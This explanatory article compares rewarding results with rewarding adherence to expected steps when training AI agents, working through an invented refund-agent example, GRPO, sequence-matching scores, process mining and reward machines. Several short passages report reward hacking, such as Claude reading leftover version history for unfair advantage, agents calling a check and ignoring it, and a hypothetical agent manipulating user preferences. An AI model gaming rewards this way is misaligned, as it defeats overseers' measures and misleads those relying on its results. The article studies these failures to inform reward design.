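# Rewarding expected steps or rewarding results in the training of AI agents

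## Steps and results as two things to reward

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Many developers train AI agents this way. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many turns, calling a software tool, reading its output, and choosing the next move.

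An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. An adherence reward rises as the agent's steps come closer to a template, meaning an expected sequence of steps or a set of permitted sequences. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) studied a broader version of this distinction in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They compared feedback on the final result with feedback on each step in school mathematics, and noted that the distinction applies to any sequence of actions.

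### How a reward changes an agent

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that fit most current work on language-model agents. The agent receives a task. At each turn it takes an action, such as a tool call or a block of code, and the environment returns an observation, such as the code's output. The trajectory is the full ordered record of actions and observations, and each recorded step is an event. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the task and everything that has happened so far. A language model builds its actions out of tokens (words or pieces of words), so multiplying the token probabilities along an attempt gives the probability of everything the agent did in it. At the end, tests inspect the state of the environment, not the trajectory, and return 1 for success or 0 for failure.

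Training changes these probabilities, using only the actions the agent has tried. After an attempt, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that makes the actions just taken more probable, and it scales the adjustment by a score. A large positive score makes those actions noticeably more likely, and a negative score makes them less likely.

The raw reward is a poor score for this purpose. Success on a task that the agent nearly always solves carries little news, while a rare success on a hard task carries a lot. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the agent usually does. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took that baseline from the agent's own attempts, in a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The algorithm samples several attempts at the same task and gives each one an "advantage":

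advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts that score above the mean more likely and those that score below it less likely. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question in that work and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on training a reasoning model.

If one of eight attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 1/8, so the success is 0.875 above the mean and each failure is 0.125 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 2.47 and −0.35, the figures in *NGRPO* (2025), which proposes a change to the method. Some versions skip the division. In *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) score correctness by the difference from the mean alone.

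If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Su and colleagues add that a group with one or two successes is not much better, because the update then depends entirely on those few attempts and is noisy. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* that eight successes also give zero advantages. A common remedy is to discard such groups and sample others, which saves computation but leaves the hardest tasks unlearned. *NGRPO* instead adds an imaginary perfect attempt to each group, so that eight real failures all fall below the mean and, by the same calculation as before, each get an advantage of about −0.33. This discourages whatever the agent tried but doesn't show it what would have worked.

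A single final score also gives little information about which steps mattered, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. In the outcome version of GRPO, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful trajectory is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that uses a process reward model, a separate model trained to score each step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.

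An adherence reward can be used with the same training method. Deng and colleagues cut an expert's solution into steps, ask the model for the next step from each intermediate point, and reward it by how closely its text resembles the expert's. Eight attempts that all miss the expert's step can still miss it by different amounts, so their rewards differ and the model can learn from them. This depends on the score being graded. A template reward that returned only 0 or 1 would give all eight failures the same score, and the model would learn nothing from them, just as with an outcome reward. Even with graded scores, Deng and colleagues discard groups whose similarity scores barely vary.

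### A refund agent

For example, a template for a customer-service agent that handles refunds could have five events: verify the customer's identity (V), look up the order (L), check that the order is eligible (C), issue the refund (R) and notify the customer (N).

The example is invented, but its parts are realistic. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, outlines a refund agent with two kinds of check. One checks for calls to the identity, refund and confirmation tools, and the other checks whether the system's final state records the refund as processed. The rule that V comes before L has a counterpart in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer service. Its retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, before giving out information about orders.

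The scoring rule in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark of the same kind, is a good model for the outcome reward. A program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final database, and checks that the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The agent may look things up in any order. For refunds, such a reward is 1 when the agent refunds the right amount on the right order and tells the customer. The strict template reward is 1 when the events are exactly V, L, C, R, N, in that order, regardless of the amounts.

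Now take three trajectories. The third uses S, a different tool that confirms eligibility just as well as C.

| Trajectory | Events | Refund | Outcome reward | Strict template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V, L, C, R, N | wrong amount | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | L, V, C, R, N | correct | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | V, L, S, R, N | correct | 1 | 0 |

Suppose these three trajectories form one training group, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the group mean. Under the outcome reward, the mean is 2/3, so trajectory 1 gets −2/3 and the other two get +1/3 each. Under the template, the mean is 1/3, so training reinforces the wrong refund, at +2/3, and discourages the two correct ones, at −1/3 each.

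However, neither reward distinguishes trajectory 2 from trajectory 3, since both earn the outcome reward and both fail the template. In trajectory 2, the agent opened a customer's order before establishing who was asking, which is the sort of thing the rule exists to prevent. In trajectory 3, it did nothing wrong. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full reward on their own benchmark after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy forbids. As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggest outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for the rest. Here, the final database reliably records the amount refunded, but it is incomplete because it doesn't record whether V came before L.

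An outcome reward also gives different failures the same score. *VICT* (2026) works through a τ-bench task in which a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat. The exact keyboard is out of stock, and the customer's stated fallback preference determines which one to send instead. An agent that picks the unavailable keyboard gets zero, and so does one that handles the keyboard perfectly but forgets the thermostat.

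Designers can patch either reward. A template would accept trajectory 3 if it listed S as a permitted substitute for C, but its author would have to think of S in advance. A template could also constrain the refund itself. Anthropic's sketch caps the amount at 100, which would still allow a wrong refund of 60. Requiring the exact amount would catch trajectory 1, but the template would then include the result as one of its steps. Similarly, an outcome reward could also check that V comes before L in the log. Many rewards in practice mix the two forms, and the pure forms are useful mainly because they make the differences easy to see.

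### Merit, template and reference policy

Three ideas often have similar names: judging a step on its merits, comparing it with a template, and keeping the agent's whole policy close to an earlier one.

Uesato and colleagues collected judgements of merit. Their annotators read a model's solution to a mathematics problem and marked the first major mistake, defined as a step that states something false or that someone would have to undo before reaching the correct answer. Steps before that point counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The annotators could see a reference solution, but they judged whether the model's step was right, so an unfamiliar route could pass. Such a judge would approve of S in trajectory 3. On trajectory 2, the verdict would depend on whether the judge knew the privacy rule.

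Deng and colleagues reward a step only for how closely it resembles the expert's, so a valid step that is worded or chosen differently scores lower. They apply this reward to the action and not to the reasoning that precedes it. Both kinds of feedback are given step by step, so both count as process supervision, and the shared label causes much of the confusion. Uesato and colleagues even class plain imitation of human-written solutions as process-based. Imitation learning is closely related to the adherence reward, but it trains the model to reproduce a demonstrator's actions directly, whereas an adherence reward scores actions that the agent came up with itself.

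The third idea, the KL penalty, involves no template. Both DeepSeek papers use this penalty, which grows as the trained policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Suppose that model skipped the identity check in most refunds. The KL penalty would then pull the agent towards skipping the check, while an adherence reward would pull it towards doing the check. The KL penalty can look like an adherence reward because an older practice, which *DeepSeekMath* describes, subtracts it from the reward at every token, where it resembles a mark for each step. GRPO takes it out of the reward and makes it a separate term. How much the penalty restricts the policy depends on the settings. *DeepSeekMath* gave the term a weight of 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy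 every 400 training steps, so the agent could end up far from the original model.

### Changed conditions, new solutions and gaming

Whether training rewards steps or results matters mostly for what the agent does after training, when nobody is checking it against the training tasks.

An agent copes with changed conditions if it still completes the task and follows the rules that apply when, after training, a tool goes offline, the company rewrites a rule, or customers start asking for things differently. If C stops working, an agent trained on the strict template has never been rewarded for trying S. An agent trained on outcomes may have been, but only if it happened to try S during training. If C always worked, it may have settled on C as firmly as the other agent. Reasoning alone can't settle which agent would cope better. Even small changes in conditions can cause trouble. When Yao and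 colleagues ran the same retail tasks repeatedly in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of them on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a given task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. The requests and databases were the same each time, and only the course of the conversation varied.

An outcome reward reinforces any working solution the agent stumbles on, while a strict template never reinforces one that nobody wrote into it. For the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised training on worked examples before reinforcement learning, on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. It then rewarded only correct answers and a fixed output format, not the reasoning itself. Developers who write tests for agents give similar advice. Anthropic calls checking for a fixed order of tool calls too rigid, since agents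 regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise recommends against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks. Rejecting a good trajectory produces a misleading score in evaluation, and in training it makes that trajectory rarer.

Outcome checks can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in *τ²-Bench* because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test allowed for. The airline might well consider this an exploit rather than a new solution, and the right label often depends on whose intentions count.

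Rewards for steps and rewards for results are both open to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. An agent rewarded for following a strict template can call the tool that checks a customer's identity, ignore the answer, and refund any amount. If only the outcome is rewarded, the agent can exploit whatever the final check leaves out. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left over from earlier attempts at the same task. DeepSeek avoided using trained models to score either outcomes or steps in reasoning tasks, after observing that reward hacking tended to occur with such models during large-scale training.

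Uesato and colleagues argued that feedback on individual actions removes one motive for gaming. Their hypothetical agent is rewarded for users' overall satisfaction, so it gains by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, a later shift in preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. They presented this as an untested argument. It also depends on the judges assessing the merit of each action, which a template does not do. Liu and colleagues reward reasoning for having the right structure. They expected their model to produce tidy structures around wrong answers, so they limited the scoring to prevent any attempt with a wrong answer from receiving a positive advantage. Under that rule, trajectory 1 would gain nothing from following the template perfectly.

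## Scoring a match with an expected sequence

The strict template in the refund example gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for anything else. Many adherence rewards are less strict, and they differ in whether they tolerate a wrong argument, a changed order, a missing step or a substituted tool. Any rule that compares only event names gives the full reward to trajectory 1, which follows the expected steps but issues a wrong refund. The harder cases are trajectory 2 (L, V, C, R, N), which breaks the privacy rule, and trajectory 3 (V, L, S, R, N), which uses a harmless substitute for C.

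### Exact and unordered matches

In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models to use tools with about the strictest rule possible. A tool call earns 1 if the output has the required format, the tool is the right one and every argument has its reference value, and 0 otherwise. The model may list the arguments in any order. The researchers also split each multi-turn reference trajectory into one task per step and supplied the earlier reference steps as context. A refund agent trained this way would see V and L already done and would earn its reward only by calling C on the right order, so it would never have to continue after departing from the reference sequence itself.

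Comparing arguments catches trajectory 1, because the amount is wrong. How much a near miss should cost is a design choice. Suppose the reference call has two arguments, an order number and an amount, and the agent gets only the order number right. Zhang and colleagues' rule gives 0. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses a graded rule:

reward = 0.2 × valid format + 0.3 × share of reference calls with the right tool + 0.5 × share of correct arguments − 0.1 × number of surplus calls

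The reward cannot fall below zero, and the wrong refund gets 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) adds up points for tool names, parameter names and parameter values, then rescales the total to run from −3 to 3. On that scale the wrong refund gets 1.5. Partial credit therefore gives a wrong refund a higher reward than no refund, which a company might not want.

These graded rules ignore the order of calls. LangChain, which makes software for building and testing agents, offers four ways to compare a whole trajectory with a reference. Strict mode requires the same tool calls in the same order, and unordered mode allows them in any order. Superset mode lets the agent make extra calls as long as it makes all the reference calls, while subset mode forbids any call not in the reference. Trajectory 2 fails only strict mode. Trajectory 3 fails all four because it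 lacks C and contains S. LangChain recommends strict mode when order matters, such as when an agent must look up a policy before authorising an action.

A graded version of the unordered match uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's calls that are in the template and the share of the template's calls that the agent made. *GeoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse maps and other spatial data, has such a score. Trajectory 2 gets 1.0, and trajectory 3, with four of five calls in common, gets 0.8. The benchmark's strictest score is the share of the sequence that matches before the first departure, so it depends on where that departure comes. Trajectory 2 gets 0 and trajectory 3 gets 0.4, which looks like the right ranking. But an agent that replaced V with an equally good identity check would also get 0, and one that notified the customer before issuing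 the refund would get 0.6.

Some scoring rules enforce only part of the order. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards an agent for completing each required step after the steps it depends on, and penalises calls beyond a budget. This suits tasks in which one tool needs another's output. It could easily miss the privacy rule, though, since an order lookup may work without an identity check.

Another remedy is to list several acceptable routes. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating agents, scores a trajectory against the listed route it matches best. If the route V, L, S, R, N is on the list, trajectory 3 gets full marks. The toolkit's documentation describes the score as optimistic because the program picks the route after seeing the trajectory. It also notes that a list of calls doesn't show whether the agent used their results. The lists also grow quickly, since three steps with two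 interchangeable tools each make eight routes.

### Edit distance and matching blocks

Edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one sequence into another. In the common Levenshtein version, inserting, deleting or replacing an event each counts as one change. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. Trajectory 3 needs one replacement, so it gets 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Trajectory 2 needs two changes to put L and V in the right order, so it gets 0.6.

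The valid alternative scores higher only because of how the measure counts changes. A variant that treats swapping two neighbouring events as a single change would give both trajectories 0.8. In both versions, the score doesn't depend on which events changed places, so swapping two harmless lookups lowers it as much as looking up an order before verifying the customer.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses edit distance for a quarter of its training reward. An insertion, a deletion or a different tool adds 1 to the distance, and the right tool with different arguments adds 0.5. The edit-distance score is e raised to the power of minus the total. If trajectory 1 differs from the reference only in the arguments of the refund call, it gets e^−0.5, or 0.61. Trajectory 3 gets 0.37 and trajectory 2 gets 0.14, so trajectory 1 ranks highest even though the customer received the wrong amount.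 DeepMind's program AlphaStar was trained with edit distance earlier, earning rewards for following human build orders in the game StarCraft II.

Deng and colleagues use a different measure, the matching-block ratio:

similarity = 2M ÷ T

T is the total number of elements in the two sequences, and M is the number that match. To calculate M, the program finds the longest unbroken block that both sequences share, repeats the search separately in the parts to its left and the parts to its right, and adds up the lengths of all the blocks. The formula is a standard tool in Python, whose documentation page *SequenceMatcher Objects* recommends faster estimates for some uses because the exact ratio is slow to compute.

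For trajectory 2, the longest shared block is C, R, N. To its left, the trajectory has L, V and the template has V, L, so only one more event can match in order. M is therefore 4, T is 10, and the score is 0.8. Trajectory 3 shares the blocks V, L and R, N with the template, so M is again 4 and the score is 0.8.

Deng and colleagues apply the ratio to the text of each step, not to the order of events, and give −1 to output in the wrong format. Text similarity can hide an important error. For example, "refund 60" and "refund 50" have a similarity of 0.89 when compared character by character.

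### Alignment with a process model

Companies needed to compare actual steps with expected ones long before language-model agents existed. The field of process mining analyses records of business processes, called event logs. Comparing these logs with a description of the process is called conformance checking. According to *Conformance checking* (Dunzer, Stierle and colleagues, 2019), each event in the log needs at least a case identifier, an activity label and a timestamp. For the refund agent, these could be the customer's request number, the label V and the time of the identity check. The events of one case, in order, form a trace, which corresponds to a trajectory.

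The description of the process is a process model. Unlike a single expected sequence, it can contain choices, loops and steps that may happen in either order. An alignment pairs the trace with one complete path through the model, using three kinds of move:

- In a synchronous move, the trace and the path take the same step.
- In a log-only move, the trace contains a step that the path lacks.
- In a model-only move, the path contains a step that the trace lacks.

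For the refund template, the best alignments look like this, with a dash where one side does not move:

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Move 5 | Move 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 2 | L | V | – | C | R | N |
| Template | – | V | L | C | R | N |
| Trajectory 3 | V | L | S | – | R | N |
| Template | V | L | – | C | R | N |

Fani Sani, van Zelst and van der Aalst (2019), in *Conformance Checking Approximation using Subset Selection and Edit Distance*, charge nothing for a synchronous move and 1 for either of the others. They then convert the cost of the cheapest alignment into a fitness score:

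fitness = 1 − cost ÷ (length of the trace + length of the shortest path through the model)

The denominator is the number of moves needed if nothing matches, with one log-only move for each step in the trace and one model-only move for each step on a shortest path through the model. Both trajectories have one log-only and one model-only move, so each has a fitness of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

This equals the matching-block ratio because, when the model is a single sequence and M events match in order, T − 2M events remain unmatched, and 1 − (T − 2M)/T is 2M/T. The two scores differ only when choosing the longest block first prevents a better overall match. The Levenshtein score differs because it counts a replacement as one change, whereas an alignment needs two moves for it.

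| Rule, comparing event names only | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unordered match (F1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Edit distance | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Matching blocks | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Alignment fitness | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Matching blocks and alignment fitness both give a privacy violation the same score as a valid alternative. If the three trajectories formed a training group, their mean under either score would be 0.87. Training would reinforce the wrong refund, which scores 0.13 above the mean, and equally discourage the other two, which each score 0.07 below it.

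If the process model allows either C or S at the third step, the tie breaks, because trajectory 3 then has a fitness of 1 and trajectory 2 stays at 0.8. But high fitness is easy to get with a loose model. Dunzer and colleagues describe the extreme case, the "flower model", which allows any activity at any time and so fits every trace. Process miners therefore also measure precision, which falls when a model allows much more than the log contains.

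Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, compute precision by taking each event, dividing the number of next steps seen in the log by the number that the model allows, and averaging the results. They combine it with fitness in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × fitness × precision ÷ (fitness + precision)

Precision suits judging a model against many runs, but it is an odd reward for a single run. Under the refund model with a choice between C and S, trajectory 3 takes one of two permitted steps at the third event and the only permitted step at every other event. Its precision is 0.9 and its F1 score is 0.95. It loses reward because the refund model permitted an extra step that the trajectory did not need.

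Lee and colleagues avoid that problem by reversing the roles. In their training for mathematics, the log is a teacher model's solution, and a mining algorithm builds the process model from the trained model's solution. A log-only move therefore marks a step that only the teacher took, and precision falls when the process model allows steps that the teacher didn't take. A language model first labels every step of both solutions as one of 20 activities, such as "Apply Theorem" or "Simplify Expression". These labels leave out the content of the step, so a correct simplification and a faulty one get the same label.

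The refund example has the same weakness, because an alignment of event names leaves out the amount. Dunzer and colleagues found that conformance checking focuses on the order of activities, though a few methods also check the data attached to them.

Alignment can also be slow. Fani Sani and colleagues say the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the model, and propose comparing each trace with only a sample of the permitted paths. This can overestimate how far a trace deviates from the permitted paths but never underestimate it. If a developer used the approximation as a reward, an agent could be penalized for taking a permitted path that was missing from the sample.

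### Automata and temporal rules

Similarity scores measure how much a trajectory departs from a template. For the refund agent, the kind of departure matters more than the amount. An automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, can distinguish between kinds of departure because its state summarises what has happened so far.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes automata that give rewards. A reward machine has a set of states, including a starting state and usually some terminal states. A labelling function detects relevant events in the environment, and each event can move the machine to a new state and produce a reward. In one example, a simulated robot must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without breaking any decorations. Picking up the coffee moves the machine to its second state, and reaching the office from there earns a reward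 of 1. Breaking a decoration ends the task without a reward. Another machine requires both coffee and mail, in either order.

A machine for refunds could look like this, with all other events leaving the state unchanged:

| State | What has happened | Events that change the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant | V leads to 1; L or R leads to rejection |
| 1 | Identity verified | L leads to 2; R leads to rejection |
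| 2 | Order found | C or S leads to 3; R leads to rejection |
| 3 | Eligibility confirmed | R leads to 4 |
| 4 | Refund issued | N leads to acceptance; a second R leads to rejection |

Trajectory 2 starts with L, so the machine rejects it at once. Trajectory 3 passes through every state to acceptance. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, trajectory 2 gets 0 for its violation and trajectory 3, a valid alternative, gets 1. The agent can also look up the order twice or check eligibility with both tools without losing reward. Trajectory 1 still gets 1, unless the labelling function outputs R only when the amount is correct.

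An agent can also receive rewards before the end of a trajectory. *RLAF* (2025) gives a reward of 5 for each subgoal reached in the correct order and 10 at the terminal state. Under this scheme, trajectory 3 would receive 35, and an agent that verified the customer, found the order, confirmed eligibility and then stopped would receive 15.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine's structure to speed up learning. A robot that reaches the office without coffee gets no reward, but the program can compute the reward for the same move in each of the machine's other states. The robot then learns from these hypothetical cases as well. They developed this method for algorithms that can learn from a different policy's experience.

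Reward machines have finite memory, so they can express sequences, loops, choices and prohibitions, but they cannot count without an upper limit. For example, a limit of three refunds per customer needs only a few extra states, but no finite machine can express the rule that refunds must never outnumber returned parcels, however many parcels there are.

Temporal logic is another way to write such conditions, as rules about what must happen eventually, or before or after something else. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) studies a reinforcement learner that has its own goal while a separate authority imposes rules of this kind. The rules can refer to features of the world that the learner doesn't observe. The paper shows that, under general circumstances, the learner can pursue its goal while conforming to the rules as far as possible.

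Elkoussy and Perez apply temporal rules to the tool calls of language-model agents. One of their examples requires every search to have a citation somewhere after it. Each rule has a weight, and the score is

compliance = 1 − total weight of the broken rules ÷ total weight of all rules

Suppose the refund agent has four rules with equal weights: no lookup before verification, an eligibility check by C or S before any refund, at least one refund, and a notification after it. Trajectory 2 breaks the first (the privacy rule) and gets 0.75, while trajectory 3 gets 1. Tripling the weight of the privacy rule lowers trajectory 2 to 0.5. A violation therefore reduces a weighted score, whereas a rejecting state fails the whole trajectory. Elkoussy and Perez note that, with uniform weights, one early arithmetic error can break every rule that depends on the result, so they put about 73% of the weight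 on the order and number of calls.

Rules can also allow tools that nobody foresaw. Dunzer and colleagues distinguish procedural models, which define permitted behaviour, from declarative ones, which define forbidden behaviour. The rule against early lookups is declarative, and trajectory 3 would satisfy it even if the rule's author had not known about S. The rule about eligibility still has to specify which tools count as a check.

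### Where templates come from

An automaton separates the two trajectories only because someone already knew that V must come before L and that S is as good as C.

Experts can write the expected sequence down directly. Elkoussy and Perez avoided most of this labour in their experiments by using a program that carried out each artificial task and generated the reference trajectory and its rules. They say domain experts would have to write the rules in real use, but did not study how mistakes in the rules would affect training. Their rules leave out timing, privacy, resource use and coordination between agents, and an agent that follows a harmful procedure perfectly gets a perfect score.

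Stronger models are a cheaper source of expected sequences. Deng and colleagues use DeepSeek's R1 model as their expert. They split its numbered solutions to 1,000 hard problems into steps and discard any solution in a different format. They make N − 1 training examples from a solution with N steps, so a small collection of solutions produces many examples. Lee and colleagues ask their teacher model for a single solution to each problem, which leaves out every other way of solving it.

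The reference data can also contain errors. Zhang and colleagues took tool calls from two collections generated by language models. They removed examples that called unavailable tools or had broken formatting, which cut one set of single-turn examples from 10,500 to 8,183. Filters like these don't catch a well-formed call to the wrong tool.

Many organisations already have written procedures, and a language model can translate them into a form that a program can check. *RM-VLM* (2026) turns plain-language task descriptions into reward machines. *MANTRA* (2026) has a language model write yes-or-no checks for each test scenario, because agents can follow the same rules through different sequences of calls. It treats these checks as a possibly imperfect attempt to capture the intent of the rules. Elkoussy and Perez skip the translation by writing their rules in terms of the tools and their arguments.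 Even a perfect translation omits anything the original document leaves unstated, such as the fact that S does the same job as C.

In *Goal-Oriented Next Best Activity Recommendation using Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe a system that recommends the next step in a business process. They extracted a directly-follows graph from companies' logs of past work, showing which activities had come immediately after which. They tried two ways of keeping the system within this graph: giving a large negative reward for any other step, and setting the probability of such a step to zero. With the penalty, the system can still try unrecorded steps during training, but with a probability of zero it can never discover them.

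Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built automata from the logs of language-model agents in twelve public datasets. Each took less than a second to build and had between 7 and 43 states. The method merges all points in the log that follow the same activity and usually drops a transition that occurs only once, so the automaton can omit a rare but valid solution. An automaton built from four models' runs on *τ²-Bench* could replay the runs of all four. Standard process-mining algorithms produced flower models from agents' logs, which allow activities in any order.

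Cho and colleagues use logs that include failed runs as well as successful ones, and they point out that examples of what happened are not enough to identify the underlying process. Suppose the refund agent's log contains several runs like trajectory 1 and several like trajectory 2. Some runs begin with L, and in others C comes directly after L. An automaton that remembers only the last event would therefore accept L, C, R, N, in which the agent never verifies the customer, even though no run in the log skipped verification.

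Sorting the runs by their results helps somewhat. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) checks a machine against different categories of trace, and traces that reached the goal should end in the machine's accepting state. But if reaching the goal means a correct refund, trajectory 2 counts as a good example.

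## What each reward makes optimal, in theory

Training pushes an agent towards the behaviour that earns the highest total reward on average, which reinforcement-learning theory calls the optimal policy. Adding points for expected steps to a reward for results can change which policy is optimal, and a theorem from 1999 shows when it does.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state of the task. Each step then earns this bonus:

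bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a short task with a definite end, such as a refund, it can be 1. The first step then earns a bonus of Φ(state 1) − Φ(state 0), the second earns Φ(state 2) − Φ(state 1), and so on. The intermediate potentials cancel, so the bonuses add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If the potential is 0 once the task has ended, every attempt from the same starting state receives the same total bonus, −Φ(state 0), so the bonuses can't change which policy is best. With γ below 1, the discounted bonuses cancel in the same way.

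Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, derives the result for individual actions. An action's optimal Q-value is the expected total reward from taking it and behaving optimally afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Subtracting Φ(current state) from both sides and rearranging gives the same equation for the task with bonuses, so:

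new Q-value = old Q-value − Φ(current state)

Every action available in a state loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards, except rescaling them by a positive factor, can make a worse policy optimal in some task. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer needs to know more about that task to be sure.

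An expected sequence of steps can serve as a potential. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent must collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depends on how many it has collected. Under the scheme in *RLAF*, a refund agent that stopped after the eligibility check would keep its 15 points. If the potential were instead 5 points per completed step and dropped to 0 when the attempt ended, that agent would gain 15 points and then lose them. Trajectory 3 would gain and lose 25 points but keep the scheme's 10 points for finishing. Going round in a loop would also earn nothing, whereas a badly designed bonus once taught a simulated cyclist to ride in circles.

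A bonus that always adds up to the same total can still speed up learning, because some algorithms estimate the value of each state and benefit from early hints. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that such a learner makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potential included in its Q-values. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are promising, and experience can later correct it. Klassen notes that the ideal guess is each state's true optimal value.

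Potential-based bonuses would not help the outcome version of GRPO. They would raise every attempt's total and the group mean by the same amount, leaving the advantages unchanged, so the agent would still learn nothing from a group of eight failures. With this version of GRPO, learning from such a group requires a bonus that gives different failures different totals, which a potential-based bonus cannot do.

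A template bonus usually gives different trajectories different totals. Under alignment fitness, trajectory 1 scores 1 and trajectory 3 scores 0.8, and the agent keeps those points when the attempt ends, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

### The price of a new route

How far a template bonus shifts the optimum is easy to calculate. Suppose the total reward is

total = outcome + λ × match

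where the outcome is 0 or 1, the match runs from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight on the match. The expected route has a match of 1 and succeeds with probability q, so it earns q + λ on average. A new route with match m and success probability p earns p + λm. The new route earns more only if

p − q > λ(1 − m)

The right-hand side is the gain in success rate that a new route needs to make up for leaving the template. With λ = 0.5 and m = 0.6, it is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If the expected route succeeds 70% of the time and the new one 85%, their average rewards are 1.20 and 1.15, so the agent does best by staying with the expected route, even though it fails twice as often.

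The price depends heavily on the matching rule. This table applies λ = 0.5 to the two refund trajectories that depart from the template:

| Matching rule | Price of trajectory 2 (early lookup) | Price of trajectory 3 (substitute tool) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50 points | 50 points |
| Unordered match (F1) | 0 | 10 points |
| Edit distance | 20 points | 10 points |
| Alignment fitness | 10 points | 10 points |
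| Automaton that accepts C or S | 50 points | 0 |

An outcome reward penalizes none of the agent's steps, even one that breaks the privacy rule. Only the automaton penalizes that violation without also penalizing the substitute.

A good template can also prevent any route with a lower match from earning a higher reward. If a new route must succeed 20 percentage points more often to make up for its lower match, it cannot earn more than an expected route that already succeeds at least 80% of the time, since no success rate can exceed 100%. For instance, an expected route that succeeds 85% of the time earns 1.35, while a new route that always succeeds but has a match of 0.6 earns 1.30.

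Keeping λ below 1 seems sensible because any successful attempt then earns more than any failed one. In the example, a success on the new route earns 1.3 and a failure on the expected route earns 0.5. But the new route still earns less than the expected route for the same result. A success on the expected route earns 1.5, and a failure there also earns more than a failure on the new route.

A developer could instead pay the bonus only when the attempt succeeds. The new route then earns p(1 + λm), the expected one earns q(1 + λ), and the new route is better if

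p ÷ q > (1 + λ) ÷ (1 + λm)

With the same numbers, a new route needs a success rate of about 81% to beat an expected route that succeeds 70% of the time, so the route that succeeds 85% of the time is now the better choice. But if every attempt in a group failed, their rewards would again be identical, and the agent would lose the guidance that made the template useful on hard tasks.

### Step rewards derived from outcomes

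*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) analyses two ways of deriving step rewards from results instead of from a template. Both start from some policy that can finish the task from any point. One uses that policy's Q-value for an action, which is the average total reward when the agent takes the action and the policy completes the rest. The other uses the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the policy's average result from the same state, so it measures how much the action improves on what the policy would usually achieve. GRPO's advantage instead compares an attempt with the rest of its group.

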